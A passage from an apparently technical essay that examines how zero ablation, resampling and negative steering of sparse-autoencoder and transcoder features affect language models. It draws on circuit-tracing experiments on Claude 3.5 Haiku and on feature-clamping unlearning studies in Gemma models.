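| None | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| M = 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| M = −1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

When the edited state is re-encoded, A's activation is 0 after both zero ablation and negative steering, so it can't distinguish them. If A has a partner P, the encoder represents the negatively steered state with P active. Otherwise, the dictionary can't represent the −8 units along A's direction, so they become part of the error, whose length rises from 6 to √(6² + 8²) = 10.

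In real encoders, moving one unit along A's decoder direction may not change A's raw score by exactly one. If it changes the score by only 0.7, zero ablation leaves a raw score of 8 − 5.6 = 2.4, and A is still partly active after re-encoding. M = −1 lowers the raw score to −3.2 and switches A off. A researcher who defined removal as "the encoder no longer detects the feature" would therefore need a negative activation of about −3.4.

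Two features can also be only partly opposed. Mayne and colleagues found that feature 14004 was strongly active on prompts without corrigible behaviour, while feature 3517 was rarely active on prompts with or without it. Their directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82. The steering vector pointed against 14004, which gave it a positive component along 3517, so 3517 was active in the autoencoder's output. Mayne and colleagues call this activation spurious because the vector is more naturally read as a negative amount of 14004. The same thing can happen with an edited state. Suppose 14004 is at 8 and nothing else affects 3517. With M = −1, the raw score of 3517 would go from about −6.6 to 6.6, and the encoder would show 3517 as active even though it had no part in the original computation.

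"Minus 14004" and "plus 3517" both describe much of the same vector. To choose between them, it helps to check how often the second feature is active on similar prompts. If it is often active, as in the pairs of Sun and colleagues, the edit probably produces an activation the model could reach naturally. If it is hardly ever active, its appearance after re-encoding suggests that the edit may be off-distribution.

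This check works directly for an autoencoder because it reads and rebuilds the same state. A transcoder does not rebuild the state it reads, so after editing its features, the check should use features from later layers or from an autoencoder trained on the residual stream there.

### Zero can be unnatural too

Setting a feature to zero always gives a value within the encoder's range, but the remaining combination of features may never have occurred. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each language, and exactly one of them is active on every token of text. Zeroing that feature leaves the token with no language feature active. Such arrangements are probably common. Dorrell shows that dictionary learning favours mutually exclusive categories. A general feature tends to split into several specific ones, or to stop firing wherever a more specific feature fires. If the categories cover every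 case, zeroing the active feature always produces a new combination.

Features that occur together raise a similar problem, though the theory limits it for pairs. According to Dorrell, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when some other feature is. If a "labrador" feature is active only when a separate "dog" feature is, training will merge or split them. Zeroing one of two features should therefore leave a combination that occurs somewhere in the training data. Dorrell tested a version of this condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features, but violations appeared when the same autoencoder processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. On French text, a feature for French loan words was active every time one grammatical feature was. Zeroing the loan-word feature there would leave the grammatical feature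 active without it, a combination absent from that text. The condition also covers only pairs and small sets, so it doesn't guarantee that ablating hundreds of features leaves a combination found in the training data.

Resampling can fail in the same way, although it uses only values that occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a state r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than any natural state. They show that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem. Natural states would fill such a box only if the value of each coordinate placed no limit on the others,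 which is unlikely for features in a language model.

Zero ablation and resampling can produce unnatural states even when every activation stays in range. Negative steering can put an activation out of range and still produce a natural state. But if the feature has no partner, negative steering usually produces a less natural state than zero ablation, because it moves past the zero-ablated state in the same direction.

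### What ordinary text leaves undetermined

If an edit does produce a new kind of state, the model's behavior on ordinary text may not help predict the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for edits with a component outside the span of the differences between observed states. For any effect such an edit might have, there is a response function that gives this effect and still matches the real model on every observed state.

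Consider a two-dimensional example in which every natural state has the form (x, 0) and the model's output is x. A second model, with output x + 100y, agrees with the first on every natural state because y is always 0. Adding 0.1 to y does nothing in the first model but raises the output of the second by 10. We can't tell the two models apart from natural data, however much we have. In the general proof, the extra term is a linear function of the part of the state that never varies in natural data, so assuming that the model responds smoothly doesn't help either.

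This result applies to zero ablation as much as to negative steering, so it gives no reason to prefer zero. The edits for M = 0 and M = −1 are multiples of the same vector, so at a given token either both stay within the span or both leave it. Staying within the span is also a much weaker condition than being natural, since a point a thousand times farther out than any observed state can still lie within it.

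Guo and colleagues found that the typical edit lay almost entirely outside the observed span, but they compared only prompts that shared a task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so the differences between them could span at most ten of the space's thousands of dimensions. They note that the full population of natural states may span far more.

A researcher with access to the model can avoid the problem by measuring its response to the edit, or by calculating the gradient at a natural state. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a *probe*, here a straight line fitted across prompts to predict the output from how far the state points along a feature's direction at the last token. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and completing simple sums. For zero ablations of single features that had some effect,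 the two methods predicted its direction correctly at these rates:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe read only the last token, while ablation removed the feature wherever it was active. For features that never fired at the last token, the probe predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. The probe's wrong answers were therefore often predictions of no effect rather than predictions in the wrong direction. The probe also predicted the size of effects poorly. For the features with the steepest probe slopes, a small push along the feature's direction at the last token typically had less than 1% of the predicted effect.

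The gradient's success suggests that zero ablation often only modestly extends how the model already responds near a natural state. Applying that conclusion to negative steering would require further tests. In the earlier tests of larger pushes, the gradient was reliable for pushes the size of a feature's highest activation but not for pushes five times as large, and M = −1 at the feature's strongest token falls between the two. Those tests also averaged the effects of pushing up and pushing down, so they would hide any behaviour specific to activations below zero. A failed prediction also need not mean that the response is unnatural, since the model's ordinary mechanisms have thresholds and other nonlinearities.

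### Measuring how unusual a state is

The simplest measure is the *norm*, or length, of the edited state. It catches some extreme edits but can rank moderate ones wrongly. In the earlier example of a feature perpendicular to the rest of the state, zero ablation shortened the state while M = −1 left its length unchanged, so zero ablation would seem less natural by this measure. Mayne and colleagues had a related problem with their corrigibility vector, which was far shorter than any normal state. Scaling it up to a normal length did not make the autoencoder's reading reliable. Subtracting one state from another had cancelled components that nearly all natural states share, such as the negative one along feature 4888, and the scaled vector still lacked them.

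Distance to natural states is more informative. A researcher can collect states from ordinary text and measure the distance from the edited state to the nearest one. A refinement, *local PCA distance*, measures how far the edited state lies outside the directions in which a group of neighbouring natural states vary. *Earth mover's distance* compares whole sets of states by the average distance that points in one set would have to move to match the other. All three measures need a baseline, because natural states also differ from one another.

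Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, using the earth mover's distance among other measures, and found that each moved states farther from the natural set than the baseline. One of the three replaced a state with its autoencoder reconstruction without editing any feature. So for sparse features, part of the departure can come from discarding the reconstruction error. The standard recipe avoids this by adding only the decoded difference to the original state.

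A third measure, which takes little compute, is the growth in reconstruction error after re-encoding, from 6 to 10 in the example above. It shows whether the dictionary can still describe the state. A dictionary may describe even a natural state poorly, especially where it has missed one side of an axis, so it makes sense to compare the error after an edit with the errors on unedited states of the same kind.

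### Harmless and harmful departures

An unnatural state doesn't always matter, and Grant and colleagues describe two harmless cases. In one, the state moves in a direction that doesn't affect a later layer's output. In the other, the layer's output depends only on the sign of some quantity, so an unusual size changes nothing. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim. How a direction controls an answer may not matter to someone who only wants to show that it *can*, but it matters to someone who claims that the model uses this direction on ordinary text.

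The harmful case is a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only after the edit. Grant and colleagues build a small network with four inputs and three hidden ReLU units, in which any positive total means class A. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and those of class B activate none. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the two classes. In one of the two cases, the output becomes 0.5, the same as for a natural A, but comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

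The answer changes because the edit lowers the fourth input from 0 to −0.5, although its natural values are only 0 and 1. The third unit has a weight of −1 on this input, so the negative value turns the unit on. At 0, all three units would have stayed off and the answer would not have changed. Negative steering of a sparse feature can likewise turn on any later feature that it normally inhibits.

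A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect on the experiment's prompts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives class A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, even though the unedited network would never choose C there. Grant and colleagues call these dormant changes and note that finding all of them would require testing every context.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the measures of distance can detect hidden pathways. They added such pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and made sure each was inactive on every test prompt. They made edits meant to change the model's choice between "he" and "she" or "is" and "are", and switched the pathways off to find exactly which edits depended on them.

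Distance from natural states at the edited layer was a poor way to detect misleading edits, meaning those that gave the intended answer through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen tested how often a measure ranked such an edit as more unusual than one that gave the intended answer by the normal route, where chance would be 50%. On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored 21–46%, so the misleading edits tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit was often enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route took a larger one. On this evidence, an edited state's closeness to natural ones does not establish that the model responded naturally.

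Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they take on natural prompts with the same answer. This removed 82–100% of the decision when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges, but only 39–70% on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was new. A check that each later feature stays below its natural maximum would presumably also miss new combinations of normal values.

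In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. Some of these edits were average differences between classes multiplied by up to five, so a large edit doesn't necessarily rely on abnormal activity. But the test would have missed nearly all new combinations of normal values, and none of the edits steered a sparse feature negatively.

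The exception came when Liu and Chen excluded the direction that normally carries the answer and used an optimiser to search for another that worked. On the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the 154 successes then depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. Searching for an edit that succeeds seems to raise the risk of finding one that relies on such neurons. Making a steering factor more negative until the output changes is a small search of this kind.

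## How circuit tracing tests a graph with negative multiples

Ameisen and colleagues usually test their attribution graphs by reversing the activations of a group of features in the original model. The researcher chooses the group, the steering factor and the layers to edit, and some of these choices make the test unlikely to fail.

### One test, step by step

To test whether features for the word "Group" supply the last letter of "DAG" in the earlier acronym example, a researcher would do the following:

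1. Choose a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, and generally want the members to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. Each member is a feature at a particular token, so the edit changes it only there.
2. Run the model normally, recording the output of every MLP and every attention pattern.
3. Choose a steering factor M and the last layer to edit.
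4. Calculate the edited MLP outputs for the layers up to that point. If mₖ is the recorded output at layer k, the edited output is mₖ + (M − 1) Σⱼ zⱼdⱼₖ, where dⱼₖ is the decoder direction that feature j uses for layer k.
5. Run the model again. Up to the chosen layer, insert the edited outputs in place of whatever the MLPs would compute. After it, let the MLPs work normally. Keep the attention patterns at their recorded values throughout.
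6. Compare the total activation of each later supernode with its original value, and see which tokens the model now predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues call this *constrained patching*. Inside the edited range, the edit can't change any MLP's output. Attention heads can still carry the change from "Group" to the end of the prompt, but they can't change which tokens they attend to.

When Ameisen and colleagues set M = −1 on the "Group" features, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. "ADA" became the most likely output at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. Two other supernodes switched off completely, and the rest kept at least 66% of their activation. The answer lost its G and kept "DA", as the graph predicts if the "Group" features supply the G. The graph doesn't specifically predict "ADA", although "ADA" does spell "NADA" when added to the N already in the prompt.

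### Why the MLP outputs stay fixed

Ameisen and colleagues avoid adding the change to the residual stream at each layer while the model runs, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers and the early writes may themselves change the later ones.

Suppose a feature adds 8 units along some direction to the MLP output at layer 1 and 4 units at layer 2. Zero ablation should remove all 12. In the original model, the MLP at layer 2 might write its 4 units because it reads the 8 from layer 1 and adds half of whatever it finds. Or it might compute them independently, from earlier information. Three ways of applying M = 0 then leave these amounts in the state:

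| Procedure | Layer 2 responds to layer 1 | Layer 2 is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract at each layer while the model runs | −4 | 0 |
| Edit layer 1 only | 0 | 4 |
| Constrained patching over both layers | 0 | 0 |

If layer 2 responds to layer 1, subtracting the feature at each layer removes layer 2's contribution twice. In an intended zero ablation, the MLP at layer 2 has already stopped writing its 4 units when the experimenter subtracts 4 more, so the multiple becomes about −0.33 instead of 0. An intended M = −1 would become about −1.67. Steering factors from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenters edited the layers in the same way.

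Ameisen and colleagues also describe *iterative patching*, which recalculates the features inside the edited range so that they can affect one another, then puts the resulting state back into the model at the end of the range. This captures more of the edit's consequences, but errors build up as the procedure repeatedly encodes and decodes the state. Another problem is that the transcoder computes these interactions, and its description of the model is what is being tested. With a negative factor, the transcoder might switch on features that the edited group normally inhibits, before the original MLPs have processed the altered state. Constrained patching prevents this inside the range, though later MLPs can still respond in unusual ways.

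### Effects that could not have failed to appear

Constrained patching has a less obvious drawback. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it nearly guarantees the direct effects in the graph.

For a direct link from feature A to feature B, the graph predicts that multiplying A's activation by M will change B's raw score by (M − 1) times the link's weight. That weight is calculated from A's decoder directions, the frozen attention patterns and B's encoder vector. The experiment adds the same decoder directions to the state, passes them through the same attention patterns and measures the result with the same encoder vector. If the edit ends at the layer where B reads the state, the prediction and the experiment are essentially the same calculation, so they would agree even if the original model used nothing resembling B.

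Suppose the graph contains a chain in which A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the score of an output token. Reversing A lowers B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The changes in C and the output are *knock-on effects*, which pass through at least one other feature. They are informative because they occur only if the model's own MLPs respond to the altered state as they would to a loss of B.

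In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply constrained patching to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They note that results in layers after the edited range can differ from the graph because a mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or because a predicted knock-on effect may not exist in the original model. They consider the model's output the most important evidence, partly because the procedure doesn't automatically change it.

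Testing each link separately would not be enough to confirm a chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive: A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. The earlier threshold example shows how the steering factor can hide this. Zeroing A lowered B's activation from 10 to 6, while M = −1 lowered it to 2. Suppose C stays on as long as B is above 5. Zeroing B would then switch C off, but zeroing A would not, because B would still be at 6. Steering A with M = −1 would switch C off, so an experimenter who tried only that value would report a chain from A to C even though C stays on when A is removed.

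### Choosing the layers

A knock-on effect can appear only in relevant layers after the edited range, because the edit fixes the MLP outputs within it. Ending the range earlier leaves more of those layers able to change in response, but it can omit some of the feature's later writes.

The features for "Analytics" show the trade-off. In the graph, they raise the score of "DAG" mostly through feature groups such as "say _A" and "say DA_" (the underscore stands for any letter), which lie in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of negative steering to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended towards the final layer. Near the final layer, the procedure itself would cause the shrinkage, because the intermediate features could no longer pass the change on. They used a large steering factor here too.

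For the main acronym results, the researchers tried different end layers for each supernode and kept the one that suppressed the answer's score most. Letting the layer range vary is reasonable because supernodes act at different depths, so a fixed range would suit some better than others. But picking the largest of several measured effects inflates the result. Suppose an irrelevant supernode had random effects on the score, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the effects for 16 end layers were independent, the strongest suppression among them would average about 1.8 points. Real ranges overlap, so their effects are correlated and the inflation would be smaller.

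An experimenter could correct for this by running the same search on randomly chosen groups and comparing the best result from each. The inflation should matter less for the intermediate supernodes than for the output, because Ameisen and colleagues chose the range by its effect on the answer's score. They acknowledge that the graph makes much finer predictions than this method tests. In principle, it should predict how editing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

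### Reversing the parts of an addition

The addition example is a better test than the acronym because it contains separate routes that an edit should affect differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, one route works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. The last-digit route includes a group labeled "_6 + _9", which is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes features for sums ending in 5.

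Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode with M = −1. Reversing the "_6" features suppressed the "_6 + _9" group and the later features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the size estimate mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. Reversing the features for numbers near 30 or near 59 suppressed the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

The fall in "_6 + _9" is probably a direct effect of the edit and adds little evidence. The changes further along are better evidence. The separation between the routes is also better evidence, since an edit that merely disrupted the model's state would probably have damaged both. The separation doesn't depend on the exact factor, provided that the same factor spares one route and suppresses the other.

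The new answers are harder to interpret. With "_6" reversed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing "_9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such "numerology".

A confident 98 is also strange for an edit meant to remove information. Without the last digit of one number, the model should spread its probability over several numbers in the nineties. But M = −1 does more than remove the digit. It also pushes against the outputs that "_6" normally supports and towards those it normally opposes, which may partly explain the 8. Reversing "_6 + _9" itself looked more like a loss of precision, with the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. Reversing the features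 for a sum ending in 95 spread them more widely.

### Replacing a feature instead of only reversing it

Lindsey and colleagues often pair negative steering with adding another group of features. This makes the test more demanding, because the graph then predicts a specific new answer, not just the loss of the old one.

Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contains a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a separate one from the word "capital" to features that promote capital cities. The researchers set each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "Texas" and added features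 for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The "_6 + _9" features were also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume, 1959, ends in 9, so their sum ends in 5. Suppressing the features had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through the later sum and output features. Constrained patching can test indirect effects of this kind. Replacing the features with "_9 + _9" features changed the predicted year to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. This result supports the proposed role of the features better than the answers of 98 and 91 do.

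Replacing features has its own weakness, because a strong enough addition might produce the new answer whatever the original mechanism was. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". They steered the "antonym" features negatively and added "synonym" features from an English prompt, at six times their activation in that prompt. The model switched to a synonym in the language of each prompt. In all three languages, the answer changed only at about four times the original activation.

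That shared crossover point is more informative than the success at six times because it suggests that the features act through a similar mechanism in each language. It also gives other researchers a steering factor to compare with their own.

Steering a feature negatively does not necessarily steer toward the feature with the opposite meaning. The antonym and synonym features have opposite functions, but all pairs of their encoder vectors have positive dot products, and the most negative dot product between their decoder directions is only slightly below zero. Steering the antonym features negatively would therefore add little or nothing along the synonym directions.

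A control in the poetry experiments addresses another concern about strong edits, that they might work just by disturbing the model. Haiku was completing a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the start of that line. Lindsey and colleagues steered both negatively, added a feature for "green", and repeated the edit at different tokens. The edit changed the final word only at the newline token before the second line, where these planning features were active. A general disturbance should have had some effect at other tokens too.

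These are all successful cases selected by the researchers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effects of the edits, so they could not adjust a group until it gave the expected result. The steering factor and the range of layers could still vary.

### Why they go below zero

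Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the model's prediction meaningfully, so they have to make it negative. Likewise, when they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often have to set it far above its typical activation. They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the edits capture those mechanisms incompletely.

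Ameisen and colleagues report several other findings that fit this explanation. They suggest that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism. When they looked for a general "say during" feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found none that was active on all twelve. In a dictionary of 300,000 features, they found one that was active on six. In their largest dictionary, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A larger dictionary might therefore require a larger group of features, or a more negative factor on a group of the same size.

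The edit also leaves reconstruction errors in place, and these are part of the mechanism. In the acronym graph, the errors at the final token have a net weight of about 0.085 on one "say DAG" feature, while the largest positive contribution from any single feature is 0.068. Zeroing that largest contributor would leave the errors pushing "say DAG" upward, as in the earlier threshold example.

Constrained patching also makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect, because the edit has to end at some layer and later MLPs can then rebuild what it removed.

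Freezing attention patterns can block an effect entirely. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows a feature for tokens following "(b)" promoting the answer "B", but doesn't show why the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention fixes the answer. They also found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and activating these on option C made the model answer "C". If such features work by changing where attention heads look, then negative steering with frozen attention would miss their main effect at any steering factor.

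However, needing a large factor doesn't by itself show that an edit is incomplete. The group may be a minor part of the mechanism, with most of the effect coming from reversing its contribution. The results for the single-feature group "say _A" fit either explanation, since it had a minor effect at M = −1 and a larger one at M = −5. The "say DA" group also had only a minor effect at −1. Ameisen and colleagues explain that groups need different strengths because the number and weights of their outgoing links differ. But we would also expect a group with few or weak links to matter less.

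Enlarging the group could separate these explanations. If zero ablation failed because the group was incomplete, adding the missing near-duplicates should make it more effective. If the whole mechanism is minor, even a complete group would need a negative factor to change the answer.

Measuring the effect in probability can also make zero ablation look weaker than it is. The model gave "DAG" a probability of 99%. If zeroing a group lowers the log-odds by 2, the probability falls only to 93%. If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, M = −1 lowers the log-odds by 4 and the probability to about 64%, and M = −1.5 lowers the probability to 40%. The negative multiples change the probability much more, but zeroing the group already lowers the log-odds. A researcher who needs to know whether a group contributes to an answer can measure that drop without steering until the answer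 changes.

### Broader tests with ablation

The case studies use negative multiples, but Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests in which they ablated every feature in a graph. These tests don't rely on a factor chosen separately for each group, and they give some evidence that the graphs are useful.

The tests use a measure called *influence*, which adds up the strengths of all the paths from one node to another. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each link's weight, then scale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its link weights. If the link from A to B has a weight of 0.4, the link from B to C has 0.5, and a direct link from A to C has 0.1, then A's influence on C is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

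Circuit Tracing ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's whole distribution of next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output through all paths in the graph predicted this change better than its direct links to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation did. The advantage over direct links suggests that the longer paths carry real information about the model.

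They then tested how features affect one another. They applied each ablation from the layer where the feature reads the state to two layers later, and measured the fractional change in every later feature. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of the change averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the links by influence and by size of effect gave the same order.

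A correlation of 0.72 is fairly strong, but it leaves open several things that a reader might want to know:

- It doesn't test whether the graph predicts the right sign, because both influence and the measured change ignore signs. If A excites C directly but inhibits it through B, the two paths may cancel in the model while adding up in the influence score.
- It doesn't test whether the graph predicts the right size, because a ranking stays the same if every large effect is half as large as expected.
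- It includes direct effects inside the edited range, which the procedure nearly guarantees. The correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

In these ablations, setting features to zero did affect later features, in roughly the order the graphs predicted. Negative factors therefore seem to be needed more to change the model's final answer than to produce a measurable effect.

The cosine similarity of about 0.8 mentioned earlier comes from a test that applied the same perturbations to the original model and the *local replacement model*, the version described by an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried perturbing the models in random directions, along features' encoder vectors, and by changing earlier features, which they considered the most natural method.

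One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models also differed by a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 0.4, so the changes at this stage could differ only in direction. After several layers, the directions agreed less and the sizes could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Directions also agreed slightly less with larger dictionaries, even though these reconstructed the model's ordinary states better.

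Ameisen and colleagues note that this decline seems at odds with the success of their case studies. The case studies are easier to pass because they mostly check whether a group of features goes up or down. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate how much to rescale the state after an edit. A large negative factor can change the length of the state considerably, so it probably makes this problem worse. Even when the graph correctly identifies which later features will fall at M = −5, it may poorly predict how far they will fall.

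## Experiments that compare zero with negative values

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make a model *unlearn* a topic, that is, lose its knowledge of that topic but keep everything else. They tested a range of values on one feature and found that setting a feature to zero often leaves the model's answer unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues reported the same finding a few months later.

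Farrell and colleagues used two small Google models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, and the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark for unlearning. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Before any edit, gemma-2b-it answered 44% of the 1,273 questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it.

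They applied each negative clamp only at tokens where its feature was already active. They also tried multiplying activations by a negative constant, which gave similar unlearning but more side effects, especially when they edited several features at once.

They measured side effects by testing accuracy on questions about unrelated subjects, such as US history and geography, and by calculating the increase in *loss* on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

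### One feature from 0 to −200

Feature 9163 comes from an autoencoder on layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers. It fires on text about evolution, adaptation and natural selection. Farrell and colleagues chose a question whose correct option, A, activated the feature, and clamped the feature to values between 0 and −200:

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change: A stays above 99% |
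| Down to −5 | Very little change |
| About −10 to −15 | A starts to fall and C rises |
| About −18 to −20 | C reaches more than 99% |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant |

The added loss stayed very small until the answer switched. At larger negative values it grew by several orders of magnitude but was still low in absolute terms. Accuracy on the unrelated subjects did not drop at any value down to −30.

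The feature's highest activation was 10.88 in a sample of 176,000 tokens from the benchmark and 2.6 in a sample of the same size from ordinary web text. At a token with an activation of 10.88, zero ablation gives a displacement of −10.88, and a clamp to −20 gives a displacement of −30.88, which is 2.8 times as large. The clamp corresponds to a steering factor of about −1.8 at that token and −10 at a token with an activation of 2.

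The usual factor of M = −1 would probably have failed here too. If the feature's activations on the question stay within its observed range, this factor would set none of them below −10.88. Clamping every active token to about −10.88 is at least as strong an edit, and it only began to change the answer.

Probabilities this close to 100% can hide a real effect, but Farrell and colleagues also looked at the logits, and the correct answer's logit began to fall in the same range, between −10 and −15. So zero ablation seems unlikely to have had a large hidden effect, though it may have had a small one. The flat stretch followed by a quick switch looks more like the earlier example, in which a later feature has a threshold.

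Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary and that zero ablation is ineffective. Their evidence is the sweep just described, which covers one feature and one question. When they edited groups of 10, 20 or 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, they used clamps from −1 to −100, so those experiments don't show what setting 50 features to zero would do. For gemma-2b-it, they also chose some features by clamping each candidate to −20 and checking whether the answer changed. This search finds features that respond to large negative values and would miss any whose effect at zero was more informative.

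### A new answer or lost knowledge

At −20 the model gave C as high a probability as it had given A. If the edit had only removed the relevant knowledge, we would expect the model to spread its probability over the options. Farrell and colleagues write that unlearning may destroy the information, which should leave the model guessing, or replace it with something else, which should leave the model consistently wrong. They say it is unclear which outcome is easier to achieve or more desirable.

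Reordering the options gives some evidence. With feature 9163 clamped, the model got the question right in 5 of the 24 orderings. Random guessing would give 6 right answers on average, so 5 is consistent with guessing. But a model that always chose the letter A would also be right 6 times, because the correct option comes first in 6 of the orderings. Unlearning can shift a model toward one letter. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU, a method that unlearns by retraining some of a model's weights, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before.

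For other features and questions, the edit changed the answer from right to wrong in 2 to 24 of the 24 orderings. A model guessing independently would get all 24 wrong only about once in a thousand attempts. A result of 24 therefore suggests that the model favors a particular wrong option or avoids the right one, which may still require some of the original knowledge. Recording the text of the chosen option in each ordering, as well as whether it was correct, would distinguish guessing from always choosing the same letter and from always choosing the same wrong answer.

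Some of the questions were also poor tests of knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42% of the benchmark's questions. Of the 172 questions that gemma-2b-it always got right, there were 39 for which it still chose the correct option under every ordering when shown only the options. If the model answers such a question from the options' length or wording, a biology feature may have nothing to do with the answer. Zero ablation would then correctly show no effect, and a clamp that changed the answer would misrepresent the feature's role.

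### Keeping the trigger and changing the direction

In this edit, the encoder determines when the state is changed, and the decoder direction determines which way. A large change in almost any direction might spoil the answers to biology questions if it were applied only to biology text.

To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept each feature's trigger but steered along the decoder direction of a randomly chosen feature. In gemma-2-2b-it, using ten features at layer 3, this greatly weakened the unlearning and added more loss on ordinary text, so the particular directions mattered there. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the features' own directions.

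For gemma-2b-it, the result may therefore come from a general disruption that falls mostly on biology text. The trigger alone could explain why biology scores fell while history scores didn't, since the edit hardly affects history text, so low side effects aren't evidence that the direction carries knowledge of biology. Both side-effect measures also rely mainly on text that doesn't activate the trigger, so they can't show how badly the edit damages the model's general abilities on biology text.

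The contrast between the two models is hard to explain from these runs alone, because the runs also differ in layer, dictionary and how Farrell and colleagues selected the features, and any of these could be responsible. In an earlier check on the single question, Farrell and colleagues clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the prompt. Some changed nothing, while others changed the answer with large side effects. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the features differed both in what text activates them and in their direction. A feature that fires on many kinds of text would cause wide damage whatever its direction.

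The choice of random direction also matters. Farrell and colleagues borrowed directions from other features, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, drew vectors uniformly from all directions in the model's space. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against one feature while the model answered ordinary requests, such as one for a soup recipe. Three of 24 responses broke down into loops or fragments, and the variety of words fell to 27% of normal. With random vectors of the same length, none of 120 responses broke down, and variety was 90% of normal.

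A uniformly random vector probably lies mostly along directions that have little effect on later layers. Another feature's direction is a more demanding control because the model writes to it at least sometimes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results on Qwen3-1.7B fit this. When they steered against sets of three features unrelated to the behaviour under study, between 8% and 54% of responses broke down, depending on the set.

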